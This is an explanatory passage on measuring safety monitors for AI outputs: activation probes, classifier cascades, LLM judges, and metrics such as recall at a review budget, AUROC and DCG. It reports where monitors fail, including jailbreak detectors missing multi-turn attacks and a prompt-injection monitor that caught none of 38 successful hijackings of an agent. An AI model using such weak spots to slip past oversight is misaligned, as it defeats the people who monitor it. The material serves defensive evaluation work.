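An activation probe takes a language model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model processes a conversation. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the token, then combines the token scores into one for the whole output. Training uses the same log loss as for a classifier but adjusts only the probe. McKenzie and colleagues took activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model.

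How a probe combines token scores matters for long transcripts. Suppose a transcript of 10,000 tokens has a harmful passage of 50 tokens that score 4 each, while the rest score −2. The average is −1.97, almost the same as for a harmless transcript. Taking the highest token score would catch the passage, but it would also flag a harmless transcript in which one token happened to score high. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores over 16 tokens during training for the same reason.

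Probes need very little extra computation because they reuse activations the model computed while writing the output. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Probes lose this advantage on old transcripts if the team didn't keep the activations, because the full model then has to process the transcripts again. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, and a team that rents a model from another company usually can't see the activations.

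### How losses add up in a cascade

Like OpenAI, the invented service could put a probe at the start of a cascade. Suppose the cascade's three stages keep 95%, 90% and 90% of the violations that reach them, and 10%, 20% and 45% of the harmless outputs.

| Stage | Violations received | Violations kept | Harmless received | Harmless kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000 | 950 | 999,000 | 99,900 |
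| Small classifier | 950 | 855 | 99,900 | 19,980 |
| Large judge | 855 | 770 | 19,980 | 8,991 |

The reviewers get 9,761 outputs, just within their budget, and the large judge reads only 2% of the traffic. Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77, although no single stage misses more than a tenth of the relevant outputs that reach it.

Longer cascades lose more of the targets. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives an example with ten stages, each keeping 95% of the targets and 52% of everything else. After the last stage, about 60% of the targets remain, along with 0.14% of the rest.

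Multiplying the stages' rates gives the exact share of violations the cascade keeps only if each rate is measured on the violations that reach that stage. Testing each stage separately on the whole reference set may give a different answer. Suppose the probe misses 50 of 1,000 violations and the classifier, tested alone on the same 1,000, misses 100. If those 100 include the probe's 50, the two stages together keep 900, but if they have no misses in common, they keep 850. Running the whole cascade on the reference set measures the combined rate directly.

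Designers also have to choose which outputs go to the stage that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues send on every output that scores above a cutoff, then combine the two raw scores, weighting the probe's 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. Kramár and colleagues use two cutoffs. They accept the probe's result below the lower cutoff or above the upper one, and send the outputs in between to a judge. In a review system, outputs above the upper cutoff could go straight to people.

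McKenzie and colleagues send the judge the outputs whose probe scores are closest to the median. This worked on their test sets, where half the items were high-stakes and the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. It would work badly in the invented service, where the median output is plainly harmless and the judge would mostly review outputs like it.

### Probes compared with judges

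McKenzie and colleagues compared the methods on about 6,500 test items from six datasets, which included medical records, attempts to provoke chatbots and conversations involving software tools. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes items and the best LLM found 55%. The probe needed about a millionth as much computation as the LLM.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a ranker would flag 9,990 harmless outputs from the invented service, roughly the entire review budget. If the results carried over, reviewers would see about 430 violations with the probe and 550 with the LLM. They may not carry over, because GPT-4o supplied the labels and removing ambiguous items probably made the test easier. "High-stakes" also differs from "violation", since a doctor's notes can be high-stakes without breaking any policy.

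The researchers first trained the probes only on synthetic examples. Training on as few as 32 items from the same source as the test data improved the probes, and with more of these items they ranked the test data better than the best prompted LLM did. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned classifiers this extra training, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes gain more from it than classifiers do.

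Google DeepMind's results are closer. Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on prompts about cybersecurity, some harmful and some not:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 6.06% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 13.51% | 26.25% |
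| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.04% | 2.64% |

The paper claims that one variant of the probe outperforms all the LLMs, but in its results table that variant has a weighted error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash had a lower error even though the researchers chose the probe's cutoff to minimise this measure on separate validation data, while Flash gave only verdicts and had no cutoff to tune.

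The first row matters most for a review queue because most traffic is ordinary. Among the invented service's 999,000 harmless outputs, a rate of 0.3% would produce about 3,000 false alarms and 0.7% about 7,000. Both would fit within the budget, but the probe's 7,000 would leave much less room for anything else. These tests covered only what users typed, and a detector of harmful requests might do better or worse on a model's replies.

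The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the LLMs. A cascade that combined the probe with Flash, referring about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either detector alone. Another setting of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The researchers warn that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

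Anthropic's study does include the model's replies. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous weapons information from a model. They set every detector to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as many as the larger, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. This figure differs from a miss rate because an attack can also fail when the model gives a harmless answer. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

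Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than averaging the scores of the two classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, so the probe and the larger classifier were less likely to miss the same attacks. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

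The team then ran a cascade on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. Running one large classifier on every exchange took 1.5 times as much computation as Anthropic's previous system, while the new cascade took 3.5% as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the cascade adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

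Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the month of real traffic produced no estimate of recall. The cascade's cutoffs also suit a filter that refuses requests. In the invented service, a flag rate of 0.05% would send reviewers 500 outputs a week, so half of the 1,000 violations would go unread even if every flag were correct. A team that can read 10,000 outputs could use the same cascade with a much lower final cutoff.

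All three studies support using a probe as the first stage, but none gives a good reason for using the probe alone to select the final 10,000 if the team can afford to run a judge on the few per cent of traffic left after that stage.

### Learned rankers and simple rules

Before adopting any of these models, a team should check whether a simple rule would do as well. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and gave an overall preference. A fixed rule predicted the overall preference by adding the four criterion scores with equal weights. Of its 26,710 predictions, 487 were wrong. The researchers asked how many of those errors a reviewer would find by checking between 1% and 20% of the predictions.

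The researchers tried three rules for ordering the predictions. One put the closest results first. Another started with the 2,222 predictions that changed under at least one of the allowed weightings. The third started with every case where the criteria conflicted, closest first. The researchers also trained two rankers on 18,674 earlier predictions to estimate the risk of an error from the four scores. The table gives the share of the 487 errors found by each rule and by one of the trained rankers, a logistic model. The other trained ranker did about as well as the logistic model.

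| Order of review | 1% | 5% | 8.3% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest results first | 3.2% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 32.1% | 64.1% |
| Weight-sensitive results first | 6.5% | 32.5% | 54.0% | 54.9% | 59.9% |
| Conflicting criteria first, then closest | 6.5% | 32.5% | 54.0% | 57.4% | 74.2% |
| Learned logistic ranker | 13.1% | 42.9% | 53.8% | 59.8% | 76.3% |

Ties explain much of the pattern. With a budget of 1%, the weight-sensitive rule has 2,222 predictions tied for 267 places. Pan and colleagues calculated that picking among them at random finds about 32 errors on average. The learned ranker can rank those predictions against each other and finds about 64. With a budget of 8.3%, the reviewer reads all 2,222, so the ties no longer matter and the learned ranker has no advantage. At 20%, the weight-sensitive rule has to fill the remaining places at random and finds far fewer errors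 than the learned ranker, but the rule that also sorts by closeness finds nearly as many as the learned ranker.

The learned rankers had a clearer advantage when the researchers also counted it as an error to predict a winner where the person had no preference. With a budget of 8.3%, the logistic ranker found 32.5% of the 2,035 errors under this definition, and the weight-sensitive rule found 23.7%. The researchers had retrained the rankers for this definition but had not changed the rules.

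These are errors in predicting preferences, not safety violations, and the rankers saw only four scores, each with three possible values. A model that reads the full text of an output has far more information, so its advantage over a simple rule could be larger. A safety team can test this on its own reference set, for example by ranking outputs from accounts with earlier violations first and counting the violations found within the review budget. If a learned ranker finds no more violations within the same budget, the rule is the better choice because it is cheaper to run and easier to explain.

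## Measuring the order at the review budget

A team can compare a learned ranker with a simple rule by counting the violations each one puts in front of reviewers. It can express that count in several ways, or grade the whole ranking from top to bottom. Different measures sometimes give different results about which ranker is better, so the right measure depends on the decision the team has to make. The measures below class every output as either a violation or harmless, regardless of severity.

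### Precision, recall and gain at the cutoff

Precision at k and recall at k are the precision and recall of a queue of the k highest-scoring outputs. In the invented service, k is 10,000, precision at k is 4% and recall at k is 40%. Precision at k divided by the base rate is the gain over random review, which is 40 here. Dividing recall at k by the fraction of outputs reviewed gives the same figure.

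Precision at k helps a team plan reviewers' work, since it determines how much they read per violation found. Recall at k is the main figure for choosing between rankers because it measures the share of violations that reach a person. The gain helps the team decide whether to use a ranker at all. At a gain of 1, reviewers would find as many violations in a random sample of the same size, which needs no model.

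Precision, recall and gain all have ceilings that depend on the budget. The service's 10% ceiling on precision also limits its gain to 100. If the service had 20,000 violations a week, recall couldn't exceed 50%, because reviewers who read 10,000 outputs can find at most 10,000 violations.

When two rankers order the same outputs and k is the same, each of these measures is the number of violations found divided by a constant, so a ranker that scores higher on one scores higher on all of them. A developer who announces that a new ranker improved precision, recall and gain at the same budget is reporting a single result.

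The violation rate in the unread remainder is also tied to recall. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive the relation by counting. Suppose there are N outputs and W violations, so the base rate π is W/N. Reviewers read a share b of the outputs and find a share R of the violations. That leaves N(1 − b) unread outputs, of which W(1 − R) are violations:

violation rate in the unread remainder = W(1 − R) / N(1 − b) = π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

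For the invented service this gives 0.001 × 0.6 / 0.99, or about 0.061%, which matches the 600 violations among 990,000 unread outputs. Even a ranker that did no better than chance would leave a rate of only 0.1%, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a ranker works well. Comparing two rankers on this rate is fair only if they ranked the same traffic.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall at k needs a test set that resembles real traffic. On a laboratory set of 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless outputs, a 1% budget lets reviewers read 20 outputs, so even a perfect ranker would have a recall of only 2%.

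Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem. The team finds the score that a set share of harmless outputs exceed, such as 1%, then calculates the share of violations above that score. Adding more harmless outputs of the same kind changes the result only by chance. This measure suits a team that flags everything above a fixed score.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can also stand in for recall at k if the team picks the right rate. The invented service's false-positive rate is just under 1%, so a laboratory result at 1% gives a fair idea of recall at the service's budget. A result at 5% would not, because that rate would mean 49,950 false alarms a week, five times what the reviewers can read.

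### Average precision and AUROC

Other measures score the whole order without a cutoff. For example, a list of ten outputs might have violations in positions 1, 3 and 8.

The team calculates average precision by measuring precision from the top of the list through each violation, then averaging the results. With violations at ranks 1, 3 and 8, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8, so average precision is 0.68. Average precision is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the cutoff moves down the list. A random order scores roughly the base rate, so a score of 0.08 is poor if half the outputs are violations but excellent if one in a thousand is. For this reason *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect mistaken tool calls, divides the area by the base rate before comparing models. Average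 precision is useful to a team whose review budget may change but will stay small.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random violation scores above a random harmless output, with ties counting half. The list has three violations and seven harmless outputs, which make 21 pairs. The violation in position 1 is above all seven harmless outputs, the one in position 3 is above six, and the one in position 8 is above two, so 15 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.71. A random order scores 0.5 at any base rate, so AUROC is convenient for early comparisons, before anyone knows the budget or how common violations will be.

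Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC is a rescaled average of recall over every possible budget, from reading nothing to reading everything. The reasoning takes only a few steps. A violation 30% of the way down the list falls within any budget above 30%, which is 70% of the possible budgets. Average recall is therefore the share of the list that lies below a violation, averaged over the violations. Harmless outputs make up 1 − π of the list, and on average a fraction of them equal to the AUROC lies below a given violation. Violations make up the other π, and on average half of them lie below a given one. Adding the two parts gives:

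average recall over all budgets = (1 − π) × AUROC + π/2

Solving for AUROC gives (average recall − π/2) / (1 − π). A finite list of N outputs adds a correction of 1/(2N) to average recall, which is negligible for a large service. At a base rate of 0.1%, AUROC and average recall differ by at most 0.0005.

The average gives equal weight to equal ranges of budget, so budgets from 0 to 1% get 1% of the weight, while budgets from 50% to 100%, which are more than any large service could review, get half.

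### Two rankers with the same AUROC

Suppose the invented service is choosing between two rankers. Ranker A spreads all 1,000 violations evenly over the top 10% of the list. Ranker B puts 910 in the top 1% and spreads the other 90 evenly over the remaining 99%.

Ranker A's recall rises steadily from 0 to 100% over the first tenth of the budgets and stays there, so its average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. Ranker B's recall rises to 91% over the first hundredth and then rises slowly to 100%, so its average is 0.01 × 0.455 + 0.99 × 0.955, which is also 0.95.

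| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Average precision | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| Violations found in 10,000 readings | 100 | 910 |
| Precision at 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Gain over random review | 10 | 91 |
| Violation rate in the unread remainder | 0.091% | 0.009% |
| Violations found in 100,000 readings | 1,000 | 918 |

At the service's actual budget, ranker B finds nine times as many violations as ranker A. With ten times as many reviewers, ranker A would be better, because it would find every violation while B would still miss 82. Ranker A would also make a good first stage in a cascade that passes on 10% of the traffic, whereas the 918 violations B would find might be too few. The AUROC of 0.95 does not reflect these differences.

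Published detectors differ in the same way. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) compared detectors of AI-written text, where false accusations are harmful. On Reddit posts, one detector had a much higher AUROC than another, but the two tied on a measure that combined performance at low false-positive rates with threshold stability. Other pairs had similar AUROCs but differed at low false-positive rates.

### When a high AUROC meets a false-alarm limit

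Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how well activation monitors stay within a false-alarm limit fixed in advance. He set each threshold on separate calibration data and applied it unchanged to the test data. A monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with the visible text, had an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 64% of its targets. A similar monitor that predicted refusals had a lower AUROC, 0.935, but caught 72%. The tasks differ, so these results don't show which monitor is better, but ranking the two by AUROC would have put the one that caught the smaller share of its targets first.

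The result was far worse for an AI agent facing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. With a threshold again meant to allow 5% false alarms, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data.

Part of the difficulty is how false alarms are counted. The agent tried each case ten times, and Gao counted an alarm on any safe attempt as a false alarm for the whole case. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and the attempts are independent, ten safe attempts have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of setting off at least one. Keeping the rate per case at 5% therefore requires a much stricter threshold. The ten attempts were a deliberate stress test, harsher than ordinary use, and there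 were only 38 cases, short of the study's minimum of 40. Still, the same arithmetic applies to any team that scores every step of an agent's session and sends reviewers the whole session. The false-positive rate per step will badly understate how many harmless sessions are in the queue.

Setting the threshold also takes many harmless examples. If a team uses the highest score among m harmless outputs as its threshold, the true false-positive rate will exceed 5% only if all m outputs missed the top 5% of harmless scores. The probability of that is 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% once m reaches 59. The same confidence takes 299 harmless outputs for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. One of Gao's settings had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, so his procedure set no threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.874. Enough harmless examples support the false-positive limit,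 but they don't guarantee that the monitor will catch any harmful outputs.

### The dispute over rare events

Many researchers consider precision-recall curves better than ROC curves when the events of interest are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that ROC plots can mislead readers. A false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent on an ROC plot, but in the invented service the false alarms alone would use up nearly the whole review budget, a problem that precision reveals immediately.

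Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that this misreads the difference between the curves. The ROC curve stays the same when the base rate changes, so it describes the ranker separately from the traffic. These positions are compatible, because the ROC curve can be accurate even though a reader has to combine it with the base rate to predict what the queue will look like.

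McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and prove that rarity is the wrong criterion for choosing between them. (AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.) The measures differ in how much they rise when different mistakes are corrected. In the list of ten outputs, moving the violation from position 3 to 2 raises average precision by 0.11, while moving the one from position 8 to 7 raises it by only 0.02. Each change corrects one of the 21 pairs, so AUROC rises by 0.05 both times.

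The choice of metric therefore depends on which mistakes matter. Average precision is suitable when false alarms are a serious problem and reviewers read only the top of the list, because it gives the most weight to improvements there. It is less suitable when missing a violation is much worse than reading a harmless output, because it gives the least weight to low-scoring violations, which then deserve the most attention. Without a particular use in mind, McDermott and colleagues see no reason to value correcting one mistake over another, which favours AUROC.

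They also found that average precision favours improvements in groups where the target is common. In a simulation with two groups, one with a base rate of 5% and the other of 1%, they repeatedly picked the change that most increased the overall area under the precision-recall curve. The ranking improved mainly for the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse for the 1% group. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking for both groups. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups' base rates were similar and clearer support where they were far apart. If scams are common and weapons instructions are rare, a review team that chooses its ranker by average precision might get one that is better at finding scams but worse at finding weapons instructions. Reporting recall separately for each type of violation would reveal this.

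*Resolving power* (2023) adds the practical objection that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and the classes are very unequal in size.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for a team that knows its review budget. Recall at that budget directly measures what the team wants, so the team should use it to choose between rankers A and B.

### A comparison at a 5% budget

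Gulati and Wunder applied this approach to real models. Each of three open models solved mathematics problems from two collections, GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and the harder MATH, and then judged its own answers. The errors were wrong answers rather than harmful outputs, so a computer could check every answer.

The researchers ranked the answers in two ways, by a judge's score and by a probe. The judge's score was the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes, this is correct", relative to "no". The probe was a small neural network, trained on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, that read the model's activations just before the verdict. Both rankings put the least trustworthy answers first, and the researchers assumed the reviewer would read the first 5%.

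The table shows the results on held-out problems. The column for the highest possible recall gives the number of answers read divided by the number of errors.

| Model and problems | Answers wrong | AUROC: judge | AUROC: probe | Highest possible recall | Recall: judge | Recall: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.848 | 0.879 | 82% | 26.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.873 | 0.858 | 62% | 30.8% | 40.2% |
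| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.697 | 0.813 | 28% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.822 | 0.914 | 27% | 20.0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.848 | 0.888 | 19% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.696 | 0.865 | 10% | 8.0% | 10.1% |

The probe found more errors in all six settings, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. Every difference was larger than chance would easily explain. For Qwen on GSM8K, AUROC did not establish which ranker was better. The judge's was slightly higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.048 in the judge's favour to 0.017 in the probe's. At a 5% budget, the probe still found 43 of the 107 errors and the judge 33, a gap of 9.3 points. The probe also had higher average precision, at 0.54 against 0.42.

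The small gains on MATH partly reflect a limit on recall. Almost half of Llama's answers were wrong, so reading 5% of them could catch at most 10.1% of the errors. The probe reached that limit. Nearly every answer it selected was wrong, compared with about 79% of the judge's selections, and it could not have beaten the judge by more than 2.1 points. Because this limit depends on the base rate of errors, comparing recall gains across services with different base rates is misleading.

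By the identity for the unread remainder, a given gain in recall lowers the share of wrong answers among unread answers more when the model makes more errors. The probe's largest recall gain, 22.5 points, lowered that share by 1.44 points for Gemma's GSM8K answers. For Llama, a gain of 10.7 points lowered it by 2.01 points, because Llama made about three times as many errors.

The probe's lead depended on the budget. At 10%, it was still ahead in all six settings, but two of the differences could have been due to chance. At 20%, it had no clear advantage for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K. A team that doubles its review budget may need to reconsider its choice of ranker.

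Gulati and Wunder also measured how much worse a judge ranks answers when it gives only a yes or no instead of a probability. For Qwen on GSM8K, AUROC fell from 0.873 with the probability to 0.582 with the bare verdict, since answers with the same verdict tie. Comparing a probe with the bare verdict would have greatly overstated the probe's advantage over the judge.

In a separate experiment, the team used its budget for computation instead of reading. A model made five more attempts at the 10% of GSM8K problems whose answers were ranked least trustworthy, then took a majority vote. Accuracy was higher when the probe chose the problems than when they were chosen at random, by 2.2 points for Llama and 0.9 for Gemma. The probe beat the judge by 1.2 points for Llama and tied with it for Gemma. The probe had learned to find wrong answers, but not to identify which ones further attempts would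 correct.

The probe did worse when it was trained on one collection of problems and tested on the other. Its AUROC was between 0.040 and 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the collection used for testing, and the judge, which needed no training, beat it in five of six comparisons. The two collections also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and the maximum length of an answer, so the loss can't be attributed to the problems alone.

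Even on familiar problems, the comparison favoured the probe, which had thousands of marked answers to learn from while the judge had none. The probe might also have learned to detect the model's uncertainty, which usually coincides with errors, rather than the errors themselves. Gulati and Wunder left out answers that the model didn't finish, about a tenth of Llama's MATH test. The tests also had errors in 6% to 49% of answers, a much higher rate than in a service where one output in a thousand is a violation. The results strongly support comparing rankers at the actual budget, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would outperform the judge on safety violations.

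### How the base rate changes precision and kappa

Like precision, Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, can collapse when violations become rare.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, provide figures that make the effect easy to see. They developed a method for making audio language models refuse harmful spoken requests, and an LLM judge labelled the models' responses. To check the judge, human annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing its verdicts:

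| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Humans: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe responses, a recall of 98.4%. It flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 13.7%. Precision was 81% (183 of 226 flagged responses), and kappa was 0.81.

In this sample, 37% of the responses were unsafe. The researchers took a set portion of the sample from each of five models, with and without the defence, and added two kinds of deliberate attack on one model. They don't report balancing the sample by label. The 37% therefore reflects the models and attacks they chose to test, and an ordinary service would not have a similar base rate.

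Suppose the judge keeps the same recall and false-positive rate while the base rate falls to 1%. Among 10,000 responses, it would catch 98 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag about 1,356 of the 9,900 safe ones. Precision would be 98/1,454, or about 7%. The judge and the humans would agree on 86.4% of the responses, but chance alone would produce 84.7% agreement. Kappa would be (0.864 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847), or about 0.11.

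| Base rate | Precision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2% (the actual sample) | 81% | 90.8% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 44% | 87.5% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 7% | 86.4% | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 86.3% | 0.01 |

At the invented service's base rate of 0.1%, the judge would flag about 138,000 outputs a week for reviewers who can read 10,000. Flagged outputs would be seven times as likely to be violations as the average output, but they would all be tied in the ranking.

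The false-positive rate would probably be somewhat different on ordinary traffic. Lin and colleagues found that all 43 false alarms followed one pattern: the model refused, then discussed the subject harmlessly, for instance by explaining the danger. Ordinary traffic contains few such refusals, so the judge might raise fewer false alarms there. It might also make mistakes that didn't come up in this sample. A team has to measure the false-positive rate on its own harmless traffic, because even a small change in that rate has a large effect on precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, cutting the false-positive rate from 13.7% to 1% would raise precision from 0.7% to about 9%.

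### Dividing by the wrong total

A miss rate should be the share of violations that the ranker missed. Dividing the misses by all outputs gives a smaller number, which makes the ranker look better.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, appear to have used the wrong denominator for a false-negative rate. They tested three chatbots with harmful requests in English and Hausa, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the responses, and had two experts check 270 of them. The judge missed 26 harmful responses. They report this as a false-negative rate of 9.6% and conclude that the judge "misses 1 in 10 violations". But 26 is 9.6% of all 270 responses, including the safe ones, and a false-negative rate should be divided by the number of harmful responses only.

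The other published figures confirm the mistake and allow an estimate of the correct rate. The judge and the experts disagreed on 36 responses, so there were 10 false alarms alongside the 26 misses, and 10/270 is the reported false-positive rate of 3.7%. Precision was 94.4%, so the 10 false alarms were 5.6% of the flags. The judge therefore flagged about 179 responses, about 169 of them correctly. The sample contained roughly 169 + 26 = 195 unsafe responses and 75 safe ones. The judge missed about 26/195, or 13%, of the unsafe responses. It also wrongly flagged about 10/75, or 13%, of the safe ones, so the paper's description of the judge as "rarely too strict" is also inaccurate.

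Lin and colleagues make the same mistake when they give their judge's false-negative rate as 3/500, or 0.6%. The judge missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses, so the rate is 1.6%.

Dividing missed violations by all outputs, instead of by all violations, understates the miss rate, and the error grows as violations become rarer. In the invented service, the ranker misses 600 of 1,000 violations, a miss rate of 60%. Dividing 600 by all 1,000,000 outputs would give 0.06%. A published miss rate is therefore suspect if it is reported without the number of violations in the test set.

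### Recall from a handful of violations

The number of violations in the reference set also limits how precisely a team can measure the ranker's recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, a set of 20,000 outputs contains about 20 violations, and recall depends only on those. If the ranker catches 8 of 20, measured recall is 40%, and catching one more or one fewer would change it by five points.

Gulati and Wunder use the Wilson interval for recall at a fixed budget, because the simpler textbook interval is unreliable with small counts. For a measured recall p on n violations, its ends are:

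[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The width shrinks slowly as violations accumulate:

| Violations in the set | Caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 12% to 77% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 37% to 43% |

Perfect results need an interval as well. If the ranker catches all 20 violations, the textbook formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, or from 57% to 100% if the ranker catches 5 out of 5. Gao's monitor caught none of 38 attacks, so its true detection rate might be as high as 9%, which would still be far below what we might expect from its AUROC.

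The formula assumes that the violations in the set are a simple random sample of all violations, each counting once. If the team graded outputs above and below the cutoff at different rates, the interval has to account for the difference. Five near copies of the same scam letter also provide little more information than one.

To compare two rankers, the team should run both on the same outputs and estimate the difference directly. On Qwen's GSM8K answers, the probe found ten more errors than the judge. The Wilson intervals for their recall overlap, at 31% to 50% for the probe and 23% to 40% for the judge. But much of that uncertainty cancels out in the difference, because both methods ranked the same answers and many errors were easy or hard for both. Gulati and Wunder drew 2,000 random resamples of the test answers, ranked each one both ways, and recorded the difference each time. The 95%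 interval for the difference excluded zero.

Pairing can't make up for a lack of violations. To measure a recall of 40% to within about ten points either way, a team needs around 100 violations. At a base rate of 0.1%, graders would have to read 100,000 randomly chosen outputs to find that many, which would take 5,000 hours at three minutes per output.

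## Measuring the order when some harms are worse than others

Recall counts every violation once, whether it is a mildly insulting reply or advice that could get someone killed. Suppose that one day's traffic includes six violations: five minor ones with a severity grade of 1 and a critical one with a grade of 3. Reviewers have time for five outputs, and three rankers produce these queues:

| Queue | Severity grades in reading order | Precision | Recall |
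|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 100% | 83% |
| B | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 17% |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 83% |

With yes-or-no labels, A and C tie, although C misses the only critical case. B looks far worse than C, although B finds it.

Yes-or-no labels can also hide changes in the model under review. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI study, tested models trained to give a safe partial answer where older ones would refuse outright. A reasoning model graded the harm in each response on four levels, from negligible to high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The new training made unsafe responses rarer and the remaining ones milder, but yes-or-no labels would have shown only the drop in frequency.

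### Discounted cumulative gain

The usual measure of order for graded items comes from research on search engines. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, proposed giving each result a value, or gain, that depends on its grade, and reducing that value the further down the list the result appears. The total is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). In its common modern form, with gᵢ as the grade of the output at rank i, it is:

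DCG = Σ gain(gᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

A linear gain equals the grade, so a critical case has a gain of 3. An exponential gain is 2^g − 1, where g is the grade, so grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 have gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7. Dividing the gain by log₂(rank + 1) leaves 100%, 63%, 50%, 43% and 39% of it at the first five ranks.

Queue A has a linear DCG of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 1.16 = 3.72. With exponential gains, the critical case in fifth place contributes 2.71 instead of 1.16, and the total is 5.27.

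A raw DCG is hard to interpret because it depends on how many violations there were to find. Normalised DCG, or NDCG, divides it by the DCG of the best possible queue, which here is 3, 1, 1, 1, 1. That queue scores 4.95 with linear gains and 8.95 with exponential ones.

| | Queue A | Queue B | Queue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear gains, no discount | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Linear DCG | 3.72 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
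| Linear NDCG | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Exponential gains, no discount | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Exponential DCG | 5.27 | 7.00 | 2.95 |
| Exponential NDCG | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

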